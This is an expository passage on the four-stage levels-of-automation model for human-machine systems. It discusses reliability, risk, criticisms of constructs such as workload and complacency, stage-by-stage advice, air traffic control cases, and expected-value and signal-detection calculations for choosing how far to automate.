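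Such figures also leave out some failures entirely. Engineers often cannot test large software for every fault, especially faults that appear only when the new part interacts with the older system around it. Parasuraman and colleagues added that automation can go wrong without any malfunction when a situation does not meet the designer's assumptions. For example, a program might predict conflicts on the assumption that aircraft follow their filed routes. If a pilot turns to avoid a storm, the program still runs as designed but gives a wrong answer. Engineers cannot sensibly estimate the probability of this kind of failure by testing components, because it depends on how often real conditions differ from the designer's assumptions.

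Reliability also affects how people use the automation, through their trust in it. Operators who have seen many errors trust a system less and may ignore it or turn it off, as people do with alarms that often sound for no reason, so they lose the benefit of its correct outputs too. The designer can reduce this distrust by making the system more reliable, but that makes complacency more likely, because people who trust an alarm that is almost always right stop checking for themselves. Better reliability therefore reduces the number of failures but may also reduce the operator's chance of catching each one.

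The other secondary criterion is the cost of wrong decisions and actions. Parasuraman and colleagues defined the **risk** of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability:

risk = *C* × *p*

Where the risk is small, it matters little if the operator is out of the loop. But the formula can assign the same risk to frequent small losses and rare large ones. An error that costs £10 and occurs once in 100 decisions carries a risk of 10p per decision, and so does an error that costs £1 million and occurs once in 10 million. Few hospitals or airlines would regard these as equally acceptable, and a designer who agrees with them has to make that judgement separately from the formula.

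The probability in the formula also depends on the level of automation. Suppose the sepsis program chooses a harmful dose 3 times in 1,000. At level 4, a doctor reads each recommendation first. If doctors catch two of every three harmful doses, 1 in 1,000 reaches a patient. At level 7, the program starts the dose and informs the staff afterwards, so all 3 in 1,000 reach a patient, although staff may be able to stop some of them early. The risk has tripled with no change in the program's reliability. Level 4 would lose this advantage if doctors became complacent and approved everything.

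The primary and secondary criteria therefore depend on each other. Complacency depends on reliability, and risk depends on complacency, so a designer who judges the effects on people first has to assume some degree of reliability. Repeating the flow chart partly solves this problem, because the designer can return to step 3 with a better estimate. This dependence is another reason that reliability may deserve more weight than the word "secondary" suggests.

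### Trading one criterion against another

Each criterion may set its own bounds, and these may not overlap. For example, operators on a busy ward might need at least level 5 to keep their workload bearable, but their situation awareness might suffer above level 4. No level would satisfy both criteria, so the designer would have to decide which harm to accept. Parasuraman and colleagues said that trade-offs between benefits and drawbacks were likely, but they called their model qualitative and gave no weights for comparing the two.

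An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a test of two levels of decision automation produces these scores, using the NASA-TLX questionnaire for workload and a SAGAT test for situation awareness:

| Measure | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 60 | 40 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 80% | 65% |

Moving from level 4 to level 6 reduces workload by 20 points and awareness by 15 percentage points. A designer who weights a point of each equally will choose level 6. Another who thinks awareness matters twice as much will compare a gain of 20 with a loss of 30 and choose level 4. Both have followed the flow chart correctly with the same data, so the procedure alone does not determine which level to choose.

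The scores also have no common unit, and some harms appear too late to be measured during testing. Changes in workload and situation awareness show up within a single simulator session, whereas skills may take months or years to fade. A designer who tests a prototype for a week will have good data on workload and situation awareness but hardly any on skill loss, and could easily give too much weight to the criteria that can be measured early.

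Leaving the weights out was arguably reasonable, because the right weights for a photocopier would be wrong for an anaesthetic machine, and a single set would have given a false impression of precision. Designers who follow the procedure still have to consider harms that the older rules left out, and they can rule out levels that do badly on every criterion. But they must decide for themselves how much harm is too much on each criterion, how to weigh everyday performance against performance after a failure, and which operators to design for. The lack of weights also makes the model hard to test as a theory, because its defenders can always attribute a bad design to the way the designer weighed the criteria.

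### Whether the criteria measure anything

A more basic objection is that workload, awareness and complacency may not be things a designer can test for. Psychologists and safety researchers raised it in two steps. First, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) extended their objection to the Fitts list, that each new machine changes the people around it, to every method of dividing work between people and machines. "MABA-MABA" abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at", the form of the list. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together, rather than refine such methods.

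This objection to the 2000 model is only partly fair, because the primary criteria are meant to judge those changes. But the flow chart does treat a level's effects on people as something a designer can determine in advance. If operators go on adapting for months after a system enters service, as Dekker and Woods's argument implies, the way of working seen in an early test may soon disappear.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized the concepts themselves, using complacency as their main example. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific things that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Explaining the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* by the crew's complacency is circular if the evidence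 for complacency is that the crew failed to check. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended focusing less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

Circularity is a stronger objection to explanations of accidents than to experiments. In the 1993 experiment, the people with automation could have detected failures as well as those who worked by hand, which would have shown the claim to be false. Investigators of a shipwreck have no similar crew working by hand to compare with the ship's crew.

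In *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to both papers. They described a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure the three concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, with computer models as a supplement. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, two controllers might keep traffic equally safe while one is near their limit and the other has capacity to spare. A test of performance alone would not distinguish them until the traffic increased. Situation awareness has a further advantage, in their view, because researchers can check what a person believes against the actual state of the world.

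Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered that it makes no sense to demand that a concept such as workload be falsifiable, because a concept "is not a statement of fact". Only a claim that uses the concept can be false, such as the claim that a certain display lowers workload. This is a good answer to the charge as the critics put it, but a claim about workload is only as testable as the method for measuring it. The three also objected that the critics had caricatured their 2000 model as "abracadabra", and listed factual and conceptual errors in the critics' description of it.

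The defence covers workload, situation awareness and trust. The first two are primary criteria in the flow chart, while trust comes in through reliability. The defence does not cover complacency, a criterion the critics had singled out.

Measures of workload that should agree often do not. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, pointed out that textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, whereas the NASA-TLX asks people about those things. They also noted that questionnaires, reaction times and bodily signals correlate only weakly with each other. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, compared the problem with lifting. Physicists can measure the force needed to lift an object, but how hard the lift is depends on the person's fitness and training. Mental work has no standard unit even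 for the demand of the task, which corresponds to that force. A designer can therefore compare two levels of automation using the same operators and measure, but should not expect to find a score above which work becomes unsafe.

Measures of situation awareness predict performance modestly. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, cited a pooled correlation of 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance (0.26² ≈ 0.07). They thought the correlation might approach 0.50 under ideal conditions, with many repeated trials. They added that self-ratings of almost any kind correlate with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5, so the link does not show that awareness is distinct from, say, not being distracted. De Winter, who lectures on workload, avoids this problem by treating workload as only the measurement itself, such as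 pupil dilation in a well-defined experiment.

A designer can use a SAGAT score without settling what situation awareness is. The procedure needs measures that change when the level of automation changes, and Endsley's review found that SAGAT usually detects differences between conditions. But because SAGAT scores correlate only weakly with performance, a level that raises the score by a few points may make little difference to how well people do the job.

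The flow chart is most useful before a system exists, when the designer has to predict its effects from earlier research, but those predictions may be unreliable. In a reply to David Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A system's effects probably depend on more than information processing, in which case predictions fail to match what people observe in real operations. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to move from artificial laboratory tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

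## Which stages may be highly automated

Parasuraman and colleagues used their criteria to reach advice for each stage. Put as rules, it looks like this:

| Stage | Highest level advised | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and analysis | High | The automation must be reliable, or operators must be able to see the raw data and know how often it errs |
| Decision | 4, the computer suggests one option | Higher for low-risk decisions, for emergencies too fast for a person, and where nobody will ever have to take over |
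| Action | High if a person makes the decision | Lower, with a deliberate human act at the end, if the machine largely makes it |

Each level is a maximum that designers need not reach. If a highly automated display gives operators nothing they need, or makes them type in data when they are busiest, the designer should choose a lower level. Level 4 is the most that a designer should normally allow for a risky decision, and the flow chart may well lead to level 2 or to no help.

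The National Research Council's 1998 panel came closer to setting targets, recommending that automation efforts focus on reliable, high-level applications for gathering, combining and presenting information, and on decision aids for controllers. But its advice was for one system, while the 2000 paper sets limits for systems of any kind.

### Acquisition and analysis

High levels of automation are acceptable at the information stages mainly because the operator still makes the decision and can check the readings behind a merged display when in doubt. If the automation is unreliable, operators need to know its error rate, so that they have a reason to check its output, and they need access to the raw data to check it against.

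This condition also determines the choice between highlighting and filtering, which the 1998 National Research Council report treated as two forms of one function. Suppose a controller is responsible for 20 aircraft, and a program picks out 4 as likely to come into conflict but misses a fifth. The controller may still notice the fifth aircraft if the display highlights the 4, but not if it removes the rest. A designer should therefore filter only if the program almost never drops an item that matters, and should otherwise highlight.

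The FAA's 2003 chapter recommends that the data behind a decision aid be either visible or accessible for checking, and allows less critical data to appear only on request. A filter with a key that brings back the hidden aircraft would be a compromise that meets this recommendation. It protects the controller less than highlighting does, because the controller must suspect an omission before pressing the key.

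Highlighting leaves the other 16 aircraft cluttering the screen, and people tend to neglect whatever a display leaves unmarked. The FAA recommends cueing the most important item when information must be updated quickly, but it also recommends making automated and other cues equally prominent, so that users look for evidence that the automation is wrong before they act. Designers cannot fully follow both recommendations. Cueing is better suited to tasks in which a slow response is the main danger, and equal prominence to tasks in which a wrong cue would do more harm.

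It is also hard to tell operators how often the automation errs, because a single figure can mislead them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pairs of aircraft is heading for a conflict, and that a detector flags 99% of those pairs but also 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, it flags 99 that are heading for a conflict and 999 that are harmless, so only about 9% of its alerts are true. Its maker could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a controller who relied on that figure would trust each alert far too much. The FAA recommends warning users that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when the event is rare.

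### Decisions

High automation of the decision stage appeared harmful on three of the four primary criteria, so Parasuraman and colleagues set the general limit there at level 4. Low-risk decisions are an exception and can be fully automated, because little harm results when the operator is out of the loop. Operators who had to make every small decision could also become too busy for the important ones.

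Some high-risk decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the examples of shutting down a nuclear reactor and aborting a take-off. A reactor may need to shut down before its operators can work out what has gone wrong. During take-off, an aircraft reaches a critical speed, known as V1, after which the pilot can no longer count on stopping on the remaining runway. If an engine fails close to that speed, the pilot may have only a second or two to decide whether to stop or continue.

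A level 4 suggestion would be almost useless in these cases, since the pilot would have no time to judge it. The FAA chapter recommends against decision aids when there is too little time to act on a decision. It also recommends that users be able to override automation, except when they would not have time to decide. Cardosi and colleagues give a more familiar example, a car's collision-avoidance system, which brakes without any input from the driver.

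The exception for emergencies applies only to the seconds in which a person cannot respond. After an automatic shutdown, reactor operators still have to keep the fuel cool, and they take over with less understanding of events than if they had been in control throughout. So a designer who automates the emergency response also has to plan what the operators will see when it ends.

High levels of automation are also acceptable, even for risky decisions, if nobody will ever have to take over. Passengers in a lift need no awareness of its controls or skill in running it, because if it fails, it stops and they wait for an engineer. A system whose operator must step in even once in ten years does not meet this condition, and by then the operator may have lost the skill. As a partial remedy for systems that keep an operator, the National Research Council panel suggested designing them so that recovery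 from a failure does not depend on skills that are likely to degrade.

Outside these exceptions, Parasuraman and colleagues require a designer who wants to go above level 4 to show that the design will not cause complacency or a loss of situation awareness or skill. For air traffic control, the 1998 panel had also required designs above that level to prevent loss of vigilance and poorer teamwork, allow recovery from failure, and provide some way to resolve conflicts if aircraft had already come too close.

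To meet this burden, designers need objective tests, including tests of what happens when the automation fails. Asking operators how well they are coping is not enough. Cardosi and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic were less aware of the situation than those who controlled it, but might rate their own awareness just as high.

The rule can be criticized for requiring designers to justify automating a decision but not leaving it to a person, who also makes mistakes. The sepsis program chooses a harmful dose 3 times in 1,000. At level 4, doctors might catch two of those three doses, but they might also reject good advice and order a harmful dose in 5 other cases. That would make 6 harmful doses in 1,000, twice as many as if the program had acted alone. Defenders of the rule could reply that this count leaves out the days when the program fails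 badly and the staff have forgotten how to manage without it, and that a designer with such figures has begun to supply the required proof. Both replies are reasonable, but patients would receive the extra harmful doses until the proof was complete.

### A deliberate human act at the end

If the machine has largely made the decision, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended requiring a deliberate human act at the action stage, so that the operator has a last chance to catch an error. If action is highly automated, so that one key press carries out a choice, they recommended keeping decision automation low, because the person will then have already thought about the choice. When both stages are highly automated, the system can carry out a wrong decision before anyone catches it.

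The 1998 panel similarly advised that controllers carry out a computer's suggestion by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it. A controller who has to speak an instruction to a pilot may notice that the altitude is wrong.

This rule is awkward to apply with the ten-level scale, because only levels 1 to 5 allow a human to take the final action. It makes more sense with separate scales for decision and action, such as those in Save's taxonomy. On those scales, the collision avoidance system TCAS fits the rule well when the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand.

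Parasuraman and colleagues took their evidence from the cockpit. Air traffic controllers change an aircraft's route by sending a clearance, which authorises the pilot to fly in a certain way. Engineers were developing data link, which sends clearances as digital messages instead of speech. The flight management computer could load such a message automatically, or the pilot could type it in. Typing makes the pilot handle every part of the clearance, so it might expose a mistake. The 1998 panel recommended that messages affecting control of the aircraft never load unless the pilot actively chooses to load them.

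The experiments give this idea only mixed support. In an early simulator study with six pilots, those using the most automated arrangement seemed to miss more faulty clearances. But the display had changed along with the level of automation, so either could have been responsible. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, varied the two separately. Nine airline pilots flew simulated descents and received some clearances that they should have refused because they led into thunderstorms, to the wrong airport, or to a point on the approach to a different runway.

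The pilots caught 96% of the clearances into storms, so the method of entry made no difference. They caught only 55% of the unambiguous routing errors. They caught 64% of these when the computer loaded the clearance and 42% when they typed it in. Hahn and Hansman suggested that typing used up attention the pilots could otherwise have given to the whole route. The difference was not statistically significant, with only 52 such errors in the analysis. The simulator's keypad also differed from the one the pilots used at work, which may have made typing harder than usual. Parasuraman and colleagues cited this work only for the workload of data entry. Its results on errors run against their rule but are too weak to refute it.

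A single key press may not be enough either. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, studied how automatic loading, time pressure and display design affected pilots' ability to notice conflicts in what the machine proposed. In the experiment reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots each flew eight descents. In every descent, either the clearance contained incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the machine. They were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. The pilots had the last chance to intervene that the rule is meant to give them, but they could not predict what the machine would do once they consented.

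Military tasks provide some support for the rule. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they controlled the weapon's release than when everything was automated. Tracking errors were smaller under both arrangements than under manual operation. However, pilots who controlled the weapon also decided whether to release it, so it is unclear whether the faster responses came from keeping the decision or the action.

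Manual entry can also introduce the errors it is supposed to catch. *Data-Entry Errors Can Lead Aircraft Off Course* (Baron, 2020), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 in Colombia. After a late change to the arrival, the captain entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer accepted only the full name for that beacon, and "R" selected another beacon, Romeo, 132 nautical miles away in Bogotá. Neither pilot checked the effect on the flight path. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 people died.

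According to the National Research Council report, both pilots and controllers find typing long messages considerably more work than speaking, and pilots complain strongly about it. In early studies, a whole exchange took about 20 seconds by data link and about 10 by radio. One remedy was to prepare messages in advance so that a single key press would send them. But this makes action highly automated again, so under the rule the sender should make the decision with little automated help.

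The Colombian accident and the two experiments with faulty clearances suggest that operators need to see the consequences of an action before they confirm it, and that retyping the details is a poor substitute. Hahn and Hansman's pilots immediately noticed every clearance into a storm when it appeared as a line on the map beside the weather, but only about half when the clearances came as text or speech. Having pilots confirm with a key press beside such a map would keep them involved and avoid most of the workload. This would help only if they looked at the map each time, and complacency may make them stop.

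### The advice applied to air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues used future air traffic control as their worked example. They accepted high levels of automation for acquisition and analysis if the equipment proved reliable. The computer could sort and highlight aircraft, project their paths and warn of conflicts. They considered high levels of decision automation suitable only for low-risk decisions, such as transferring an aircraft to the next sector. For riskier decisions, the computer could at most suggest a preferred option. If designers automated these decisions further, they should leave some of the final action to a person.

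Suppose a storm forces an aircraft onto a new path that crosses another aircraft's. Under this advice, the computer may detect the conflict, display both paths and propose that one aircraft descend. The controller decides whether to accept the proposal, perhaps knowing that the pilot has reported turbulence below. If the controller accepts, a key press could send the instruction, because a person has made the decision. If the computer instead sent the instruction unless the controller objected within 30 seconds, the design would be at level 6, and its designer would have to prove it safe.

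Highly automating information analysis seems the safest part of this advice, but a level that is acceptable on an ordinary day can still leave controllers unable to manage when the automation fails. Better information lets controllers handle more aircraft, and the National Research Council panel warned that automation which increases capacity will also make traffic denser. Safety after an equipment failure depends on how far the time available exceeds the time people need to respond, and denser traffic leaves less time. Suppose the typical controller needs 20 seconds to resolve a conflict after a failure, while the slowest need 60. If the traffic allows 90 seconds, everyone has enough time. If denser traffic allows only 40, a planner who uses the typical time will still see a margin of 20 seconds, although the slowest controllers will be 20 seconds too late. The panel wanted policy makers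 to know how much the estimated margin depends on which response time planners use.

Some planners preferred to let aircraft choose their own paths and have controllers step in only when necessary. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, called this "management by exception" and tested it by taking controllers, pilots and dispatchers through a future situation. They described a dilemma in which a controller who intervenes early has little evidence of a problem and may restrict aircraft needlessly, while one who waits for clear evidence may have too little time to solve it. The same difficulty can arise at levels 6 and above when the automation chooses instead of the pilot.

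The work can also be divided by flight. The Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany, has been developing a system that would fully automate services for simple, routine flights and leave complex ones to controllers. This resembles the exception for low-risk decisions, but it covers whole flights instead of single decisions. The exception for systems that nobody has to take over would not apply, because a routine flight may become complex when the weather changes, and the controller may then have to take over an aircraft that the system has been handling alone.

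### Could decision automation be equally reliable?

One objection is that the advice treats the stages unequally without good reason. Reliability is one of the paper's own criteria, so if a decision program is as reliable as a program that gathers and combines information, its designer could reasonably ask why it should stop at level 4 when the other program may have a high level.

Parasuraman and colleagues replied that reliability in tests would not be enough, because complex, changing environments produce conditions that designers did not foresee. In its 1997 National Research Council report, the panel had already argued that no designer or automated system can predict every possibility, so the operator's experience and judgement will be needed.

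But unforeseen events upset information automation too. The 1998 panel gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger, which no analyst would have predicted. That event threatened the displays rather than a computer's choice of action, so the reply needs a further reason for treating decisions differently.

One reason to automate the handling of information more highly than decisions is that a wrong picture of the situation must still pass through a person's decision before it does harm, whereas a machine that chooses and acts has no such check. This depends on how well people check, and a controller who trusts a false picture will confidently make a bad decision. A better reason is that making a decision requires a program to predict how others will respond and assess how bad each outcome would be, as well as represent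 the present situation. A program may have the exact positions of two aircraft and still be unable to predict whether a pilot will follow an instruction correctly. This argument is strong for air traffic control but much weaker for a machine that sorts letters, where the outcome of each choice is easy to predict.

The reply also assumes that people handle unforeseen events better than machines do. In 1998 the panel had good grounds for thinking so. It judged that controllers could clearly outperform automation on problems that needed creativity or knowledge from distant fields. The decision aids of the time mostly followed rules that engineers had laboriously collected from experts, so they could not respond sensibly to situations the rules did not cover. The panel thought that learning systems might eventually reduce this labour but were "not far enough along for operational use".

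That judgement no longer holds for learning systems in general. A program that learns from examples can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, so it may have an answer even in conditions its designers did not foresee. That answer may still be wrong, and a high score on familiar cases does not show how well the program will do on unfamiliar ones. Part of the reply therefore still holds, but designers now have to test whether the program or the operator copes better with rare conditions.

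The expected harm to the operator's awareness and skills depends much less on the technology of 2000, and more reliable programs may even increase complacency. If a program became better than air traffic controllers in both ordinary and unusual conditions, there would be little point in relying on them to correct it, and the exception for systems in which no human has to take over could apply. But it could not apply while controllers still had to keep aircraft apart themselves whenever the equipment failed.

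## Evidence from calculation

The case for stopping at level 4 depends on how often machines and people fail and how much harm their failures do. A designer who knows or assumes these numbers can calculate which arrangement does less harm on average and which numbers most affect the result.

### Person or machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. They used expected-value theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The calculation needs five quantities:

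| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Prior probability of failure: how often something is really wrong |
| *m* | Probability of a miss, when something is wrong |
| *f* | Probability of a false alarm, when nothing is wrong |
| *M* | Cost of a miss, including the lost benefit of catching the failure |
| *F* | Cost of a false alarm, including the lost benefit of rightly doing nothing |

The person and the machine each have their own *m* and *f*. The other three quantities are the same whoever does the job. Compared with perfect detection, the average loss per case is

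loss = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

and the better choice is whichever has the smaller loss.

Suppose a pump is failing in 1 of every 100 checks. An operator misses 10% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. An automatic detector misses 2% of the failures but raises a false alarm in 4% of the other checks. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100, the average cost per check is 0.11 units for the operator and 0.06 for the detector. If a miss costs 20 units, the averages are 0.03 for the operator and 0.04 for the detector. The two averages are equal when a miss costs about 37 times as much as a false alarm. If the pump failed a tenth as often, that ratio would rise to about 375, because the detector would still raise about as many extra false alarms but catch a tenth as many extra failures.

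In some cases the exact costs do not matter. If the detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better at any cost ratio, and if a miss is so disastrous that false alarms hardly count, the designer can compare only the miss rates. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That criterion would not settle the pump case, because the operator and the detector can both miss a failure.

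This is the old rule of giving each task to whoever does it better, but it also takes the consequences of errors into account. Unlike the Fitts list, it can therefore favour the detector in one plant and the operator in another, even if their abilities are the same in both. Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that the method can also be used to compare modes of automation, which is closer to the choice in the four-stage model.

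### When a higher level does more harm

To compare two levels, a designer has to count what happens when the automation fails and the person takes over. The following example is invented. A hospital can let its sepsis program suggest a treatment (a moderate level) or start the treatment and then inform the staff (a high level). Let *q* be the chance that the automation fails on a given decision, *e* the rate of harmful errors while it works, and *r* the chance that the staff recover from a failure before it does harm. Then

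harm per decision = (1 − *q*) × *e* + *q* × (1 − *r*)

The high level has fewer routine errors, but the staff recover less often because they are less involved.

| | Moderate level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine error rate, *e* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance of recovery, *r* | 90% | 50% |
| Harm per decision if *q* is 0.2% | 0.42% | 0.20% |
| Harm per decision if *q* is 1% | 0.50% | 0.60% |

The high level does less than half as much harm when the program fails twice in 1,000 decisions, and more harm when it fails ten times. The two levels are equal when

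*q* / (1 − *q*) = (difference in *e*) / (difference in *r*) = 0.003 / 0.4

which gives a *q* of about 0.74%. This assumes that an unrecovered failure is as bad as a routine error. If it is ten times as bad, the right-hand side is ten times smaller and the crossover falls to about 0.075%, so a program that fails once in 1,000 decisions would already be too unreliable for the high level.

This result supports the advice of Parasuraman and colleagues to limit a decision's level of automation according to its risk. It does not support capping every risky decision at level 4, since a sufficiently reliable program does less harm at the high level even when its failures are severe.

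A designer can sometimes choose a level of automation without knowing how well people recover from failures. If nobody at the high level ever recovered, the crossover would be a failure rate of about 0.33% with equal costs, or 0.033% with failures ten times as costly. Below that rate, the high level is better however complacent the staff become.

The formula also helps assess the worry that better reliability breeds complacency. At the high level, half of all failures already go unrecovered, and that share can at most double, so any improvement that cuts the number of failures by more than half must reduce the harm they do. Complacency could do more damage at the moderate level, where staff recover 90% of failures. If the program's failure rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, but greater trust in it lowered the staff's recovery rate to 50%, unrecovered failures would stay at 1 in 1,000 decisions despite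 the fivefold improvement in reliability.

### How many alarms are true

Recovery usually begins with noticing that something is wrong, and operators often rely on an alarm for that. Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when hazards are rare, as the example of the aircraft conflict detector showed. Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of 1,000 cases, and that an alarm sounds for 99.9% of hazards but also for 5% of harmless cases. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

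P(hazard, given an alarm) = (0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2%

In 100,000 cases there would be about 100 true alarms and 4,995 false ones.

The reason is easier to see when the rule is written with odds, as in Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*. The odds after an alarm equal the odds before it times the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. Here the alarm multiplies the odds by about 20, but they start at 1 to 999 and so end at about 1 to 50. Perfect detection would hardly change this result, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms true.

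Signal detection theory predicts how many more hazards a detector will miss if its threshold is made stricter. It measures a detector's sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance in standard deviations between its average reading when a hazard is present and its average reading when none is. If the readings follow normal distributions with equal spread, the detector in the example has a *d′* of about 4.7. With a threshold that gives false alarms in only 0.1% of harmless cases, it would catch 95% of hazards. In 100,000 cases, the stricter setting misses about five more hazards and avoids about 4,900 false alarms, so it is better unless a miss is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

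Even that comparison overstates the benefit of the looser threshold, because it assumes that people answer every alarm, however many are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an automated aid may outperform the person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. If staff ignored one alarm in five, they would respond to only 80 of the 100 hazards under the loose setting, compared with 95 under a strict setting whose alarms they always answered.

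Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined this problem in cars, where practical limits on sensors make perfect detection difficult. Färber and Paley used detectors in the road surface to record 35,689 pairs of vehicles on Interstate 40 in Albuquerque, and estimated 173 crashes for every million times that the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, if a warning system caught 99.99% of impending crashes and gave false alarms in only 0.01% of other stops, about one in three of its alarms would be false. The true proportion of false alarms may be lower, because the estimate leaves out near-crashes that drivers avoided by braking.

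When the condition is common and the sensor is good, the calculation can instead favour obeying the machine without question. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of an alert indicating that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the operator agrees with the alert, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore almost 750 shekels for inspecting the container and less than 0.2 for starting the cleaning immediately. The operator should comply even when suspecting that the alert is false, because the sensor is much more accurate than the operator's judgement.

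The operator in this example only passes on the machine's output and so has no real share in the decision. A rule requiring a deliberate human act at the end, such as a key press, would add no protection unless the operator had information that the sensor lacked.

How much a second judge can add depends on how good each judge is. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best sensitivity that a person and an automated detector can reach together is

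*d′* (together) = √(*d′* (person)² + *d′* (machine)²)

If the person's *d′* is 1.5 and the machine's is 2, together they can reach 2.5. Where hazards and harmless cases are equally common, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the person alone would be right 77% of the time, the machine 84% and the pair 89%. If the person's *d′* is 0.5 and the machine's is 4, the pair reaches only 4.03. The figures for the pair are upper limits, because they assume that the person judges each case independently, knows how accurate the machine is and gives its output the right weight. If the operator always agrees with the machine, the pair is no more accurate than the machine alone.

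### Models that predict the operator

The formulas so far take the operator's behaviour as given. Researchers use computational models to try to predict it from the design of the equipment and the demands of the work. Many of these models start with whether the operator notices a failure, because an operator cannot recover from one that goes unnoticed. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, compared a model of visual attention with pooled results on how often pilots failed to notice unexpected events that mattered for safety. A "black swan" in this literature is a failure so rare that nobody is looking for it.

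Angelia Sebok, Wickens and their co-workers later built a model of noticing into three design tools, with NASA funding. In that model, people take longer to notice a signal that is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking, and longer still under a heavy workload. People who have not noticed a change on a display within 5 to 10 seconds will probably never notice it, so the model penalises designs in which an important change is easy to overlook at first.

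| Tool | What it models | How the developers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT) | Pilots using a flight management system | Five expert raters used it to assess three designs | It ranked the designs in the order the developers expected |
| MIDAS-FAST | Operators of a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station | 36 highly trained people used the arm with three degrees of automation | Predicted and observed responses to failure correlated at 0.97 |
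| S-PRINT | Astronauts who move the arm while watching the cabin's air supply | A decision aid vanished without warning in a simulation | Correlations of 0.99 for the time to detect a fault and 0.88 for the time to repair it |

The MIDAS-FAST model compares three ways of moving a robotic arm: by hand, by hand with the recommended path on the display, and by autopilot. The autopilot moves the arm smoothly, so there is less to watch, and operators expect it to work. The model therefore predicts that operators using the autopilot will look less often at the displays that would reveal a wrong path, and will detect failures later.

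S-PRINT combines four features of the automation that affect the response to a failure: its degree (a single ordering in which later stages and higher levels both count as more automation), its reliability, how conspicuous the sign of failure is, and whether the decision aid gives wrong advice or none. The program then simulates the operator's work task by task. Its output includes the detection and repair times that a designer needs to estimate *r*. If the simulated operator needs more than 60 seconds in a third of repeated runs, and the system allows only 60, *r* is about 67%.

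Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, say that models of this kind have to be realistic and tested against data. The tests are encouraging but small. S-PRINT's correlations use only four conditions, and two unrelated sets of four numbers would correlate at 0.88 or more, in either direction, about one time in eight. A correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a model that predicted that every repair would take half its real time could still score 1.00. ADAT's test was the weakest, because it compared the tool's ratings with specialists' existing beliefs about the three designs and did not measure any pilot's performance.

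The models are also poor evidence for the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. S-PRINT, for example, includes a higher degree of automation as one of the features that worsen the response to a failure, so its output alone cannot confirm the effect. Only the match between that output and people's responses measured in the experiment counts as evidence.

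### What calculation cannot supply

In the hospital example, *e* is the easiest number to find because routine errors are common enough to count, while the other two are harder. If the hospital has only an estimate like the earlier .997 from 1,000 trials, the true value of *q* could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.87%. That range includes both crossovers, 0.075% and 0.74%, so 1,000 trials would be too few to choose a level under either assumption about costs. To be reasonably sure that *q* is below 0.075%, the hospital would need about 4,000 cases without a failure.

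The recovery rate is also hard to estimate. If 10 of 20 doctors recover from a failure at the high level, the 95% confidence interval for *r* is 27% to 73%. With everything else in the example unchanged, the crossover could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

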